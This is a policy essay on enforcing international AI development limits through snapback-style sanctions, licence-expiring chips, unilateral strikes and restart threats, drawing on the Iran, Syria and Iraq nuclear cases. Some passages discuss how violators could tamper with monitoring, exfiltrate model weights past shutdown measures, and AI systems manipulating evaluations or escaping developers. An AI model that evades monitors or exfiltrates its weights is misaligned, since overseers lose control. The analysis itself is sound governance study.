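The deal lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions, and Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, set out how they could return. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure was as follows:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". It did not need a finding by inspectors.
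2. Council members had 10 days to submit a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody did, the Council's president had to submit one.
3. The Council had to vote on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the draft failed, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state could stop the process by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. The restored sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had properly signed while the deal was in force.

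Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but this vote was about keeping the old sanctions lifted. A veto could only help to bring them back, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France could each cast one. The members also had no wording to negotiate, because the old resolutions returned unchanged.

A complaint was supposed to go through the deal's own dispute procedure first. Under paragraph 36, a joint commission, foreign ministers and an optional advisory board had up to 35 days to consider it, unless the parties agreed to take longer. With the steps that followed, the full route would have taken about 65 days.

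### The thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) notified the Council on 28 August 2025, citing "clear factual evidence" that Iran was not meeting its commitments (E3, 2025). In a separate statement, the E3 put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at more than nine significant quantities, roughly enough for nine bombs, and said that the IAEA could not account for it.

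The 30 days also gave the two sides time to bargain. The E3 had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, but the Europeans considered it insufficient. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that four Council members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto.

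Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin on 26 September. France's delegate complained that Iran still would not say where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium was, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned the night after the vote.

The Europeans had been far slower to start the procedure. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and the E3 complained formally in January 2020 but then waited more than five and a half years to go to the Council. They had a reason to wait, because Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier. The E3 finally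 acted as the clause neared its expiry on 18 October 2025. Snapback had reduced the Council's decision to 30 days, but more than six years passed between Iran's first breach and the return of sanctions.

### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Russia rejected the notification the day after the E3 sent it. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.*, passed on a foreign ministry statement that the Europeans had skipped the joint commission and themselves violated the resolution. In Russia's view, their letter therefore created no obligations for anyone. The E3 maintained they had taken all the necessary steps. After the vote of 26 September, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

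The disagreement has continued. According to Security Council Report (2026), China, Russia and Iran say the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear file ended on 18 October 2025. The E3 and their supporters say that all the old sanctions are in force, along with the committee and expert panel that oversee them.

The sanctions could return without a vote in their favour, but the Council still had to agree on how to supervise them. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop it from discussing the sanctions committee. Reuters (2026) reported that they lost by 11 votes to 2. They could not block the discussion because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. But *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) links the dispute to the Council's failure to agree on leaders for any of its committees that year. By September the Iran committee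 still had no chair and no experts, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (The National, 2026).

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the expert panel's mandate, although 11 Security Council members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The panel would have reported violations of the Iran sanctions, which the two countries had been unable to veto. An AI agreement that imposes sanctions automatically would also have to provide the staff and money for enforcement automatically.

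### A standing resolution for every state

Snapback applied only to Iran, and Resolution 2231 declared that the deal set no precedent for any other state. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed a general version after he left the agency. The Security Council would adopt a standing resolution in advance, without naming a country, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states.

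From then on, an IAEA finding of noncompliance would start a fixed sequence. The state would first have to give inspectors wider access than the normal rules allow, until they had resolved their questions. If it did not cooperate, it would have to suspend uranium enrichment and the separation of plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). If it still refused, other states would end military cooperation with it. Goldschmidt also wanted to stop a violator from escaping inspection by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear material and equipment would remain under inspection after it left.

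In Iran's case, the first of these obligations would have applied from the Board's finding in September 2005. The Council made nothing compulsory until July 2006, so a standing resolution could have saved ten months. It would not have shortened the 22 months the Board took to reach its finding, and might have lengthened them, because governments that hesitate to call a state noncompliant would hesitate more if their vote set off binding demands.

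The Security Council has never adopted a standing resolution of this kind, and one for AI would be harder to pass. A nuclear resolution would mainly affect states without nuclear weapons, so the five permanent members would be making rules for others. The United States and China lead in AI, and either could veto a resolution that covered its own laboratories.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews a licence

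Sanctions also take time to work after governments have agreed on them. An expiring chip licence could halt a training run directly, because the chips would stop working unless they regularly received new permission.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which manufacturers would build thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would control some logic that the chip cannot work without and hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To renew the allowance, the circuit would generate a random number, which a licensing authority would sign with a secret key. The circuit would then check the signature using a matching public key fixed in the hardware. Because the number would be new each time, an operator could not reuse an old licence. If the allowance ran out, the circuit would halt its part of the logic and the chip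 would stop working.

Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The processor could permanently disable the chip if someone opened the case. A less severe scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

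The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If the authority stops renewing weekly licences, the chips run for another three and a half days on average and seven at most. In seven days, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed used earlier, which is 24 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To keep such a site below that limit, the licence would have to expire within seven hours. But with licences that short, a brief failure at the authority could shut down compliant data centres.

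Whoever holds the keys can shut down other people's computers. If one government held them, it would gain leverage that Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable. If each government licensed its own chips, a violator could keep renewing its own licenses. One proposal would require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If the United States and China both had to sign, each could stop the other's forbidden run by not signing, but it could also stop all the other's permitted work. Under majority rule, no government could block another's work alone, but a violator with enough allies in the group could keep its chips running. Nobody has worked out in detail how to choose the governments or what should happen when one of them fails to answer.

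Ansari rates hardware off-switches as technically plausible but still in need of research and development. Ansari gives control by several governments the lowest of four ratings, "speculative", because no prototype exists. Estimates from 2024 suggest that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If serious work began in December 2026, the switches would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Scher and colleagues think that adapting existing chips might take only one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

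The switches would also have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips. Ansari doubts that the smallest circuits have room for proper protection against attacks that read or disturb their electronics. A government could defeat the switches on a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The greater danger is a secret flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a batch. Ansari therefore recommends a standard like the IAEA's, under which tampering should leave evidence but need not be impossible. Inspectors would have to find that evidence before the training run ended, so they would again depend on quick detection.

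### Deadlines and triggers in AI proposals

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains several triggers that do not rely on special chips. Its American-Chinese executive council would oversee a technical body that runs the monitoring.

| Trigger | What follows | Deadline | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer plans a run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | None, but the run cannot start without approval | Either country's inspectors can refuse approval |
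| Monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour | The technical body can pause the run, or all runs of that kind | None; the pause lasts until the body considers the run safe | Either council member, by veto |
| A party raises a concern | The accused must acknowledge it and then explain | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Nobody |
| Credible information points to a suspected site | The council can order an inspection | Access within 24 hours of the order | Either council member |
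| The council finds a violation | It can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | None | Either council member |
| Credible evidence shows a project aimed at superintelligence | A state may take "Protective Actions", normally after milder measures | None | Nobody in advance; the council reviews the action afterwards |

The approval rule works like snapback, since a large run stays forbidden unless both countries agree to it. But the rules on inspections and violations have the opposite effect, because the council acts only by consensus and the draft makes no exception for an accused member. Either China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory.

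Scher and colleagues based the 5-day limit on a 10-day limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention and say that it may need to be shorter. If an accused government used all five days and the council then ordered an inspection at once, inspectors could be waiting until the end of the sixth day. By then a site with 100,000 chips could have passed the treaty's limit about twenty times over. The pause order would be faster, but it applies most naturally to runs that the technical body is already monitoring.

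Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries agree on early warning signs and on which development steps would slow or stop when those signs appear. The signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing. They could also include sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

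Agreeing on warning signs would be easier than agreeing on a permanent speed limit, because neither government wants to lose control of its own systems. But the proposal sets no numerical levels for the signs and no length for the pause. If the parties had to decide during a crisis whether AI was doing too much of the research, arguing over the warning sign would delay the response again. Most of the signs are also visible only from inside a laboratory, so triggering the pause would depend on evaluators with access.

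### How many alarms would be false

A trigger with a precise level can still go off by mistake. Suppose that an agreement covers 200 data centres, that inspectors check each one weekly, and that a check wrongly reports a violation 0.1 per cent of the time. The number of false alarms is

200 × 52 × 0.001 = 10.4 a year

If one real violation occurs in ten years and the inspectors catch it, they will have had about 104 false alarms in the same period. The share of alarms that are real is

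1 ÷ (1 + 104) = 0.95 per cent

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though 99.9 per cent of checks on innocent sites are correct. Checking daily would catch a violation sooner, but at the same error rate it would produce 73 false alarms a year.

A second check would help a great deal if its errors had different causes from those of the first. If it wrongly confirmed only 1 per cent of false alarms and never missed a real violation, about one false alarm would be confirmed over ten years, and roughly half of the confirmed alarms would be real. The gain would be much smaller if the same unusual but permitted work caused errors in both checks.

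Inspectors could also limit the chance of false alarms over the whole monitoring period. The power-meter test by Kimpson and colleagues limits the chance of a false alarm at an innocent site to 1 in 1,000, however long monitoring lasts. Across 200 sites, inspectors would expect at most 0.2 false alarms in total. If they detected one real violation, it would make up at least 83 per cent of the expected alarms. The earlier caveats about simulated data and permitted training apply here too.

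### Iraq in 2003

A government that acts on a false finding can do far more harm than the suspected violation. In early 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had returned the previous November after almost four years away. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of these weapons.

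On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons, said their remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

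Political leaders chose the war in Iraq after months of debate and without the Council's explicit authorisation. No automatic rule caused it, so removing automatic triggers from an agreement would not prevent a similar mistake. The inspectors were already there and could have kept inspecting, but in an AI dispute, months of further inspection might allow a forbidden training run to finish, unless the agreement also required the run to stop during the investigation.

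### A short halt first, penalties later

The usual remedy is to impose a short halt quickly after an alarm, allow inspectors to lift it, and apply penalties only after an inquiry. In the example above, if each false alarm stopped a site for three days, the 200 sites would lose 31 of their 73,000 operating days each year, or 0.04 per cent.

If every site has 100,000 chips, and assuming an hour on one chip is worth $2, a three-day halt costs $14.4 million. The 104 false halts in ten years would cost about $1.5 billion, which would be worth paying to stop one violation that would do more than $1.5 billion in harm. The same alarm would be a very poor reason for a military strike or a trade embargo, because the target would be innocent more than 99 times out of 100.

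A developer who has broken no rules loses little when a halt stops a training run, because the run can resume from the last saved copy. Halting a data centre that runs finished models would do more harm, because its customers would lose service at once. A halt should therefore apply only to large training runs wherever inspectors can separate these from other work. This is easier with a licence for each run than with a switch that stops the whole chip. A halt comes too late if the violator has already copied the model's weights elsewhere.

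The rules for ending a halt matter as much as those for starting one. If a halt always ends after a fixed time, a violator only has to keep inspectors out until then. If it lasts until everyone is satisfied, a rival can use a false alarm to hold up a competitor for months. One solution would be to end the halt after three days if inspectors have had full access and found nothing, but to continue it for as long as the operator refuses access. An innocent operator would then have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

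The draft by Scher and colleagues limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. If the 200 sites were split evenly between two countries, each would have about five false alarms a year, well within the limit. But a violator could use up the year's inspections by deliberately triggering alarms at harmless sites.

### Whether states would accept automatic penalties

Critics object that powerful states will not sign away their freedom to decide. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises this objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China could each disable the other's computing, but would lose their own by doing so. Before giving a rival that power, a government would want to know how the two sides would settle disagreements without using it. In one scene of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery,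 and the two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until they agree on a ban.

The critic also points out that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal, such as radar showing incoming missiles, whereas the sign of danger from AI might be an agreement among experts who often disagree. A government might also fear that its rival would shut down everyone's chips for some other reason, for example because the rival's economy depended on them less. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, but that even case-by-case bargaining with open research would improve on the present situation. The critic doubts that a better procedure is available, because probably no rule would suit both Washington and Beijing.

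Experience partly supports the objection. Iran accepted snapback because it wanted the existing sanctions lifted, and the permanent members did not apply the rule to themselves. But in 1995 the United States and many other countries accepted a similar rule at the World Trade Organization, where rulings in trade disputes take effect unless every member, including the winner, objects. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges. The appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now avoid a binding ruling by appealing.

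The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. Its technical body could issue pause orders quickly, but the executive council needs consensus to appoint the body's head and adopt its budget. The United States or China could keep the post vacant or block the budget, much as Russia and China have left the Iran sanctions committee without experts.

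## States acting alone against a violation

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block the executive council, so the draft also lets a state take "Protective Actions" without asking anyone first. A government that acts alone doesn't need votes, agreed wording or a shared budget, but it still has to notice the violation, judge the evidence and decide whether to act. Governments did all three before bombing nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, and most of the dates are public.

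### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building in the desert of eastern Syria. Israeli spies had copied photographs of its interior from a Syrian official's computer, in December 2006 by one account and in March 2007 by another. Israel therefore took about six to nine months to respond effectively after obtaining strong evidence.

Detection had been much slower. American officials later said construction may have begun as early as 2001. Syria had added walls and a roof to hide the building's shape, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

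The IAEA's inspectors did not hear of the reactor until April 2008, seven months after the bombing, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). They visited the site once, that June. Within seven weeks of the attack, Syria had removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest. Samples contained uranium particles, which Syria said came from the Israeli missiles. Syria also said the site's pumps supplied a water treatment plant five kilometres away, but it had connected them to the plant only after the bombing.

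In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The following month the Board found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* (2011). The Council took no action.

Comparing Israel's months with the IAEA's years is a little unfair to the agency. Israel and the United States had kept their evidence from the inspectors, and the bombing gave Syria a reason and an opportunity to clear the site. In its 2011 report, the IAEA regretted that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could find out what it was. But an earlier tip might not have helped. Syria refused for years to answer the inspectors' questions, and the reactor could have been running before the agency's Board reached a finding.

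Israel turned out to be right about the building. After the Assad government fell in late 2024, the new government let the inspectors in. Murphy (2026), citing the agency's director general, reports that the reactor had been almost complete and was of a type that could quickly have produced material for weapons. Inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). In September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end its finding of noncompliance, according to a separate article by Murphy (2026).

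The bombing destroyed the reactor, but its fuel stayed hidden in Syria for 19 years. Without a reactor, Syria could not use the fuel to make plutonium, much as a developer cannot use a model's weights without chips. Syria would have needed an enrichment plant to make a bomb from the uranium. It never rebuilt the reactor, so the attack succeeded even though the attackers had not found everything.

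Correct intelligence about the reactor did not settle whether to bomb it. Israel first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but he refused because American intelligence had not established that Syria had a weapons programme. The CIA's director feared a war, while his Israeli counterpart expected Syria not to retaliate if Israel kept quiet and spared President Assad a public humiliation. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, and Assad described the target as an empty military building. Nobody could hide the destruction of a large commercial data centre in this way, because its customers would lose service at once.

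### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance. Israel attacked Iran early the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Despite the close timing, no public evidence shows that the finding caused Israel's attack.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024 and had originally aimed to carry it out in April. President Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a new nuclear deal, and the deadline had just passed. The finding concerned nuclear material and sites that Iran had failed to declare years earlier. Israel could not have planned such an operation overnight, though the finding may have made the attack easier to justify.

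The delay is better measured from April 2021, when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States waited more than four years after that to act, although neither needed anyone else's vote.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Syria: photographs to bombing | 6 to 9 months |
| Syria: IAEA's first information to the Board's finding | 3 years 2 months |
| Syria: Board's finding to its withdrawal | 15 years 3 months |
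| Iran: first 60 per cent enrichment to first Israeli strikes | 4 years 2 months |
| Iran: Board's finding to first Israeli strikes | 1 day |
| Iran: first Israeli strikes to the second war | 8½ months |

A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but in July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. The attacks wrecked the known enrichment plants, which Iran would need to produce highly enriched uranium in bulk. But Iran kept the inspectors out of the bombed sites and would not say where its existing stock was.

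A second war began in February 2026 and led to the June memorandum, which left the fate of the uranium to further talks. In September the agency reported progress in Syria but none in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It still could not resolve its questions about undeclared Iranian sites, ynet reports. After two rounds of bombing, Iran probably had far less capacity to enrich uranium, but other governments knew less about what remained.

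The missing uranium is a closer parallel to a finished AI model than the Syrian fuel is, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment work and a few vehicles could carry the whole stock. Even so, a government that found the uranium could take it away, but one that found a copy of a model's weights could not know whether there were others.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, based a theory of AI deterrence on attacks like these. Hendrycks runs an AI safety non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the theory, if a state tries to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly spoil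 a training run, openly attack the computers or, at the extreme, fire missiles at data centres. The three believe the great powers are already in this position, with or without a treaty.

The theory rests on four premises:

1. Superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, whether its owner kept control of it or lost it.
2. Other states can tell in time that a project is becoming dangerous.
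3. AI projects are easier to attack than to defend, because data centres are large, exposed and slow to replace.
4. States would accept the risks of an attack to avoid falling behind, and each knows this about the others.

The second premise depends on intelligence that is hard to get. Satellites can show how big a data centre is and how much power it draws, but not whether AI systems inside have taken over the research that improves the next model. Intelligence agencies would need spies, hacked networks or employees willing to talk to learn that. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, assumes that China has deeply penetrated the American AI companies. If he is right, China might get its warning. But nobody outside the intelligence services can check his assumption, and the companies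 would tighten their security after the first attack.

The warning would also have to come early. If a government took as long to act as Israel did in 2007, and its rival's training run lasted 4.4 to 8.6 months, the response would come at about the end of the run or after it. An attack is most useful early, when there are few chips to destroy, but the evidence is also weakest then.

Even a very successful attack might not gain much time, because new chips keep arriving. Suppose that a country's stock of chips grows *g*-fold a year and an attack destroys a share *s* of it. If deliveries continue as planned, the country regains its former stock after

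t = ln(1 + s) ÷ ln(g)

With *s* at 90 per cent, this comes to 5.6 months if the stock grows fourfold a year and 8.1 months if it grows 2.6-fold. The country would then have about half the chips it would have had without the attack. Its government could speed up recovery by giving every surviving chip to one developer. If the leading developer had used a fifth of the country's chips before the attack, the surviving tenth would immediately give it half its previous computing power.

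Destroying the chip factories would hold back a rival for longer. But the most important ones are in Taiwan and supply most of the world, so an attack would harm many countries that had broken no agreement. Attacking would also be harder for China than for the United States, which has about seven times as much AI computing power and therefore many more targets.

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war but also achieves less. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to its last saved copy, and an attacker that reveals a software flaw by using it probably can't use it again. The attacker might do better by corrupting the work so subtly that nobody noticed, but it might then have little idea whether it had succeeded.

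Most critics of MAIM doubt the fourth premise. The victim might retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. A hesitant leader would have no single event, such as a missile launch, to signal that it was time to act. And a state that believed itself close to permanent dominance might accept enormous damage to get there. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi would find the proposal very interesting if its assumptions held, but points out that it needs several.

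Iran's response to sabotage in 2021 supports the critics. On 11 April an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. Iran may have wanted to take that step anyway, but the sabotage did not deter it and gave it a public justification.

A government might mistakenly bomb a data centre that was only serving customers, and a victim of covert sabotage might blame the wrong country. Even if the attackers identified the right project, they would risk war without eliminating the model if its developers had already copied the weights elsewhere. MAIM therefore works, if at all, only before there is a finished model to copy.

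### Plan A's data centres within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's Plan A uses a similar threat, but an agreement would give each side the means to carry it out. Under the plan, the United States and China hold back their most dangerous AI research but keep adding chips. If the agreement collapsed, the extra chips could let both race ahead much faster than before. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement began, so a government that broke the deal could expect to lose the computing power it had gained.

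In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggests that new American chips should run only while China keeps sending them a code, and new Chinese chips only while the United States does the same. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country bordering China, such as Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in a country bordering the United States, such as Canada. Either country could then seize the other's data centres without attacking its territory, which would be far less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in the suburbs of Washington. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their chips before giving them up, which would have the same effect as a seizure.

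The host countries would receive money, could see the work inside, and might get part of the computing power. Kokotajlo says another country would probably accept if Canada refused.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates how quickly this system would have to work. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* starts from the plan's own figures. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, then another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If that burst would have taken a year in 2030:

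| Start of the burst | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed compared with 2030 | Length of the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | About 15 hours |

Under Gan's more cautious rule, doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, which gives about five weeks in 2033. Kokotajlo's own rough estimate for that year is a month. On any of these estimates, codes that lasted a week would use up much of the time available. By 2040, on Forethought's figures, even a code that lasted a day would be too slow.

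Kokotajlo proposes publishing data centres' research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies, foreign governments and academics could all raise the alarm. He thinks this would catch a violation almost as quickly as possible, while monthly audits would leave a developer free to commit violations between visits. This is plausible for work that appears in the logs, but Forethought worries that a violator could tamper with the monitoring itself, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. The violator could also disable the shutdown codes in advance and send troops to defend its data centres.

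The violator might also save its model, because destroying data centres does not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Forethought expects a violator to keep sending out copies as it goes along. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would guard against this by limiting the data connections so severely that copying a model out would take decades, and by having guards check for storage devices on everyone who leaves.

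That limit would be very strict. For two terabytes of weights to take 20 years to leave a data centre, the centre could send out no more than about 25 kilobits a second. If an AI system writes 50 short word fragments a second for each user, this is enough for roughly 16 people at a time. A research site might manage with that, but a data centre that serves millions of customers could not, and would need other ways to tell the weights apart from ordinary answers.

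### Whether a government would press the button

Forethought's main concern is that the wronged country would not carry out its threat to shut down the violator's data centres. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, and under Plan A the same fear would discourage the victim of a violation from responding. If the United States cheated and China shut down the new American data centres, the United States would do the same to China. China could avoid that certain and immediate loss by joining the AI race instead and hoping it turns out well.

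The destruction would also weaken China relative to America. In Plan A, each country keeps some chips in protected storage, in the same proportions as before the deal. Forethought calculates that if both sides destroyed everything else, China's computing power would fall from roughly half of America's to a tenth. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, the two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their robot industry. As their economies came to depend more on AI, this destruction would become more expensive and the threat of it less believable.

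Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge but considers this an advantage, because nobody would destroy data centres over a tariff. He concedes that if one country raced ahead with AI systems that were probably but not certainly safe, the others might be too frightened to act and might just hope that nothing went wrong. He argues that this would still be better than today's race, because everyone would have had years to study the danger.

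Forethought suggests that one possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but people could no longer catch a mistake before the attack. In the earlier example of weekly checks on 200 sites, fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real. An automatic system would need an error rate many times lower before anyone could trust it with such an attack.

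The forum post *AI 2040* criticises the plan from the other direction, for having no procedure to settle disputes too small to justify wrecking two economies. In the scenario, the Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American officials want to ban the method because a model that gains new abilities after release makes earlier safety tests unreliable, but Chinese regulators consider the method safe. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since the two presidents can settle the dispute only through bargaining and threats.

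In the interview, Kokotajlo says disputes of this size call for ordinary diplomacy. The United States might impose tariffs or export controls, or leave China out of the next Olympics. These measures would carry little risk of war, and governments could reverse them if they had misread the evidence. But they would work slowly. The INF and Iran disputes lasted for years because governments kept disagreeing but were unwilling to go further, and Plan A would let this happen again.

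Forethought leans towards a different agreement, which would stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. This agreement would be less dangerous if it collapsed, and it wouldn't require anyone to destroy anything. Kokotajlo calls it a reasonable alternative, but objects that algorithms, unlike chips, can't be destroyed once they are invented.

### Resuming development

A government can also respond by restarting the work it had paused. This doesn't threaten any country's territory or require other countries' cooperation, but nobody has measured how long restarting AI work would take. Two arms control cases suggest that a government can take the first steps quickly but will wait much longer for useful results.

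On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union broke an informal halt to nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years. The United States held an underground test two weeks later, but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. When the two countries negotiated a partial test ban in 1963, American military leaders wanted to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. In August 2019 the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended, but its army did not send a launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024.

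The equivalent for AI would depend on what the government had kept ready. If it had working data centres and a pretrained model, it could apply more reinforcement learning and have a better model within weeks. If it had to pretrain a new one, it would need another three to nine months. In Gan's main example, a restart delay of more than about five months is too long. If the government had only chips in storage, it would also have to house, power and connect them. xAI took four months to build Colossus, which was exceptionally fast.

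A government that keeps a pretrained model and idle chips to stay ready for a violation can respond quickly, but it can also cheat just as quickly, and its rival cannot easily tell which it intends. The two countries could store their unfinished models under joint seal, so that neither could open one without the other knowing. Both would then have a short breakout time, but each would get immediate warning if the other broke a seal.

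Restarting is the only one of these responses that does not depend on finding the violator's chips or copies of its weights, because the government tries to match the forbidden model instead of disabling it. For the same reason, restarting cannot undo an attack the violator has already carried out with the model, or regain control of a model that has escaped its developers.

A mistaken restart would kill nobody, but it would be hard to reverse. The accused country, having broken no rule, would see its rival openly training a more powerful model and would probably do the same. A government could lower this risk by keeping inspectors on site during the restart and stopping at the capability level it believed the violator had reached. To judge that level, it would need to know how capable the hidden model was, and a violator would have strong reason to mislead it.
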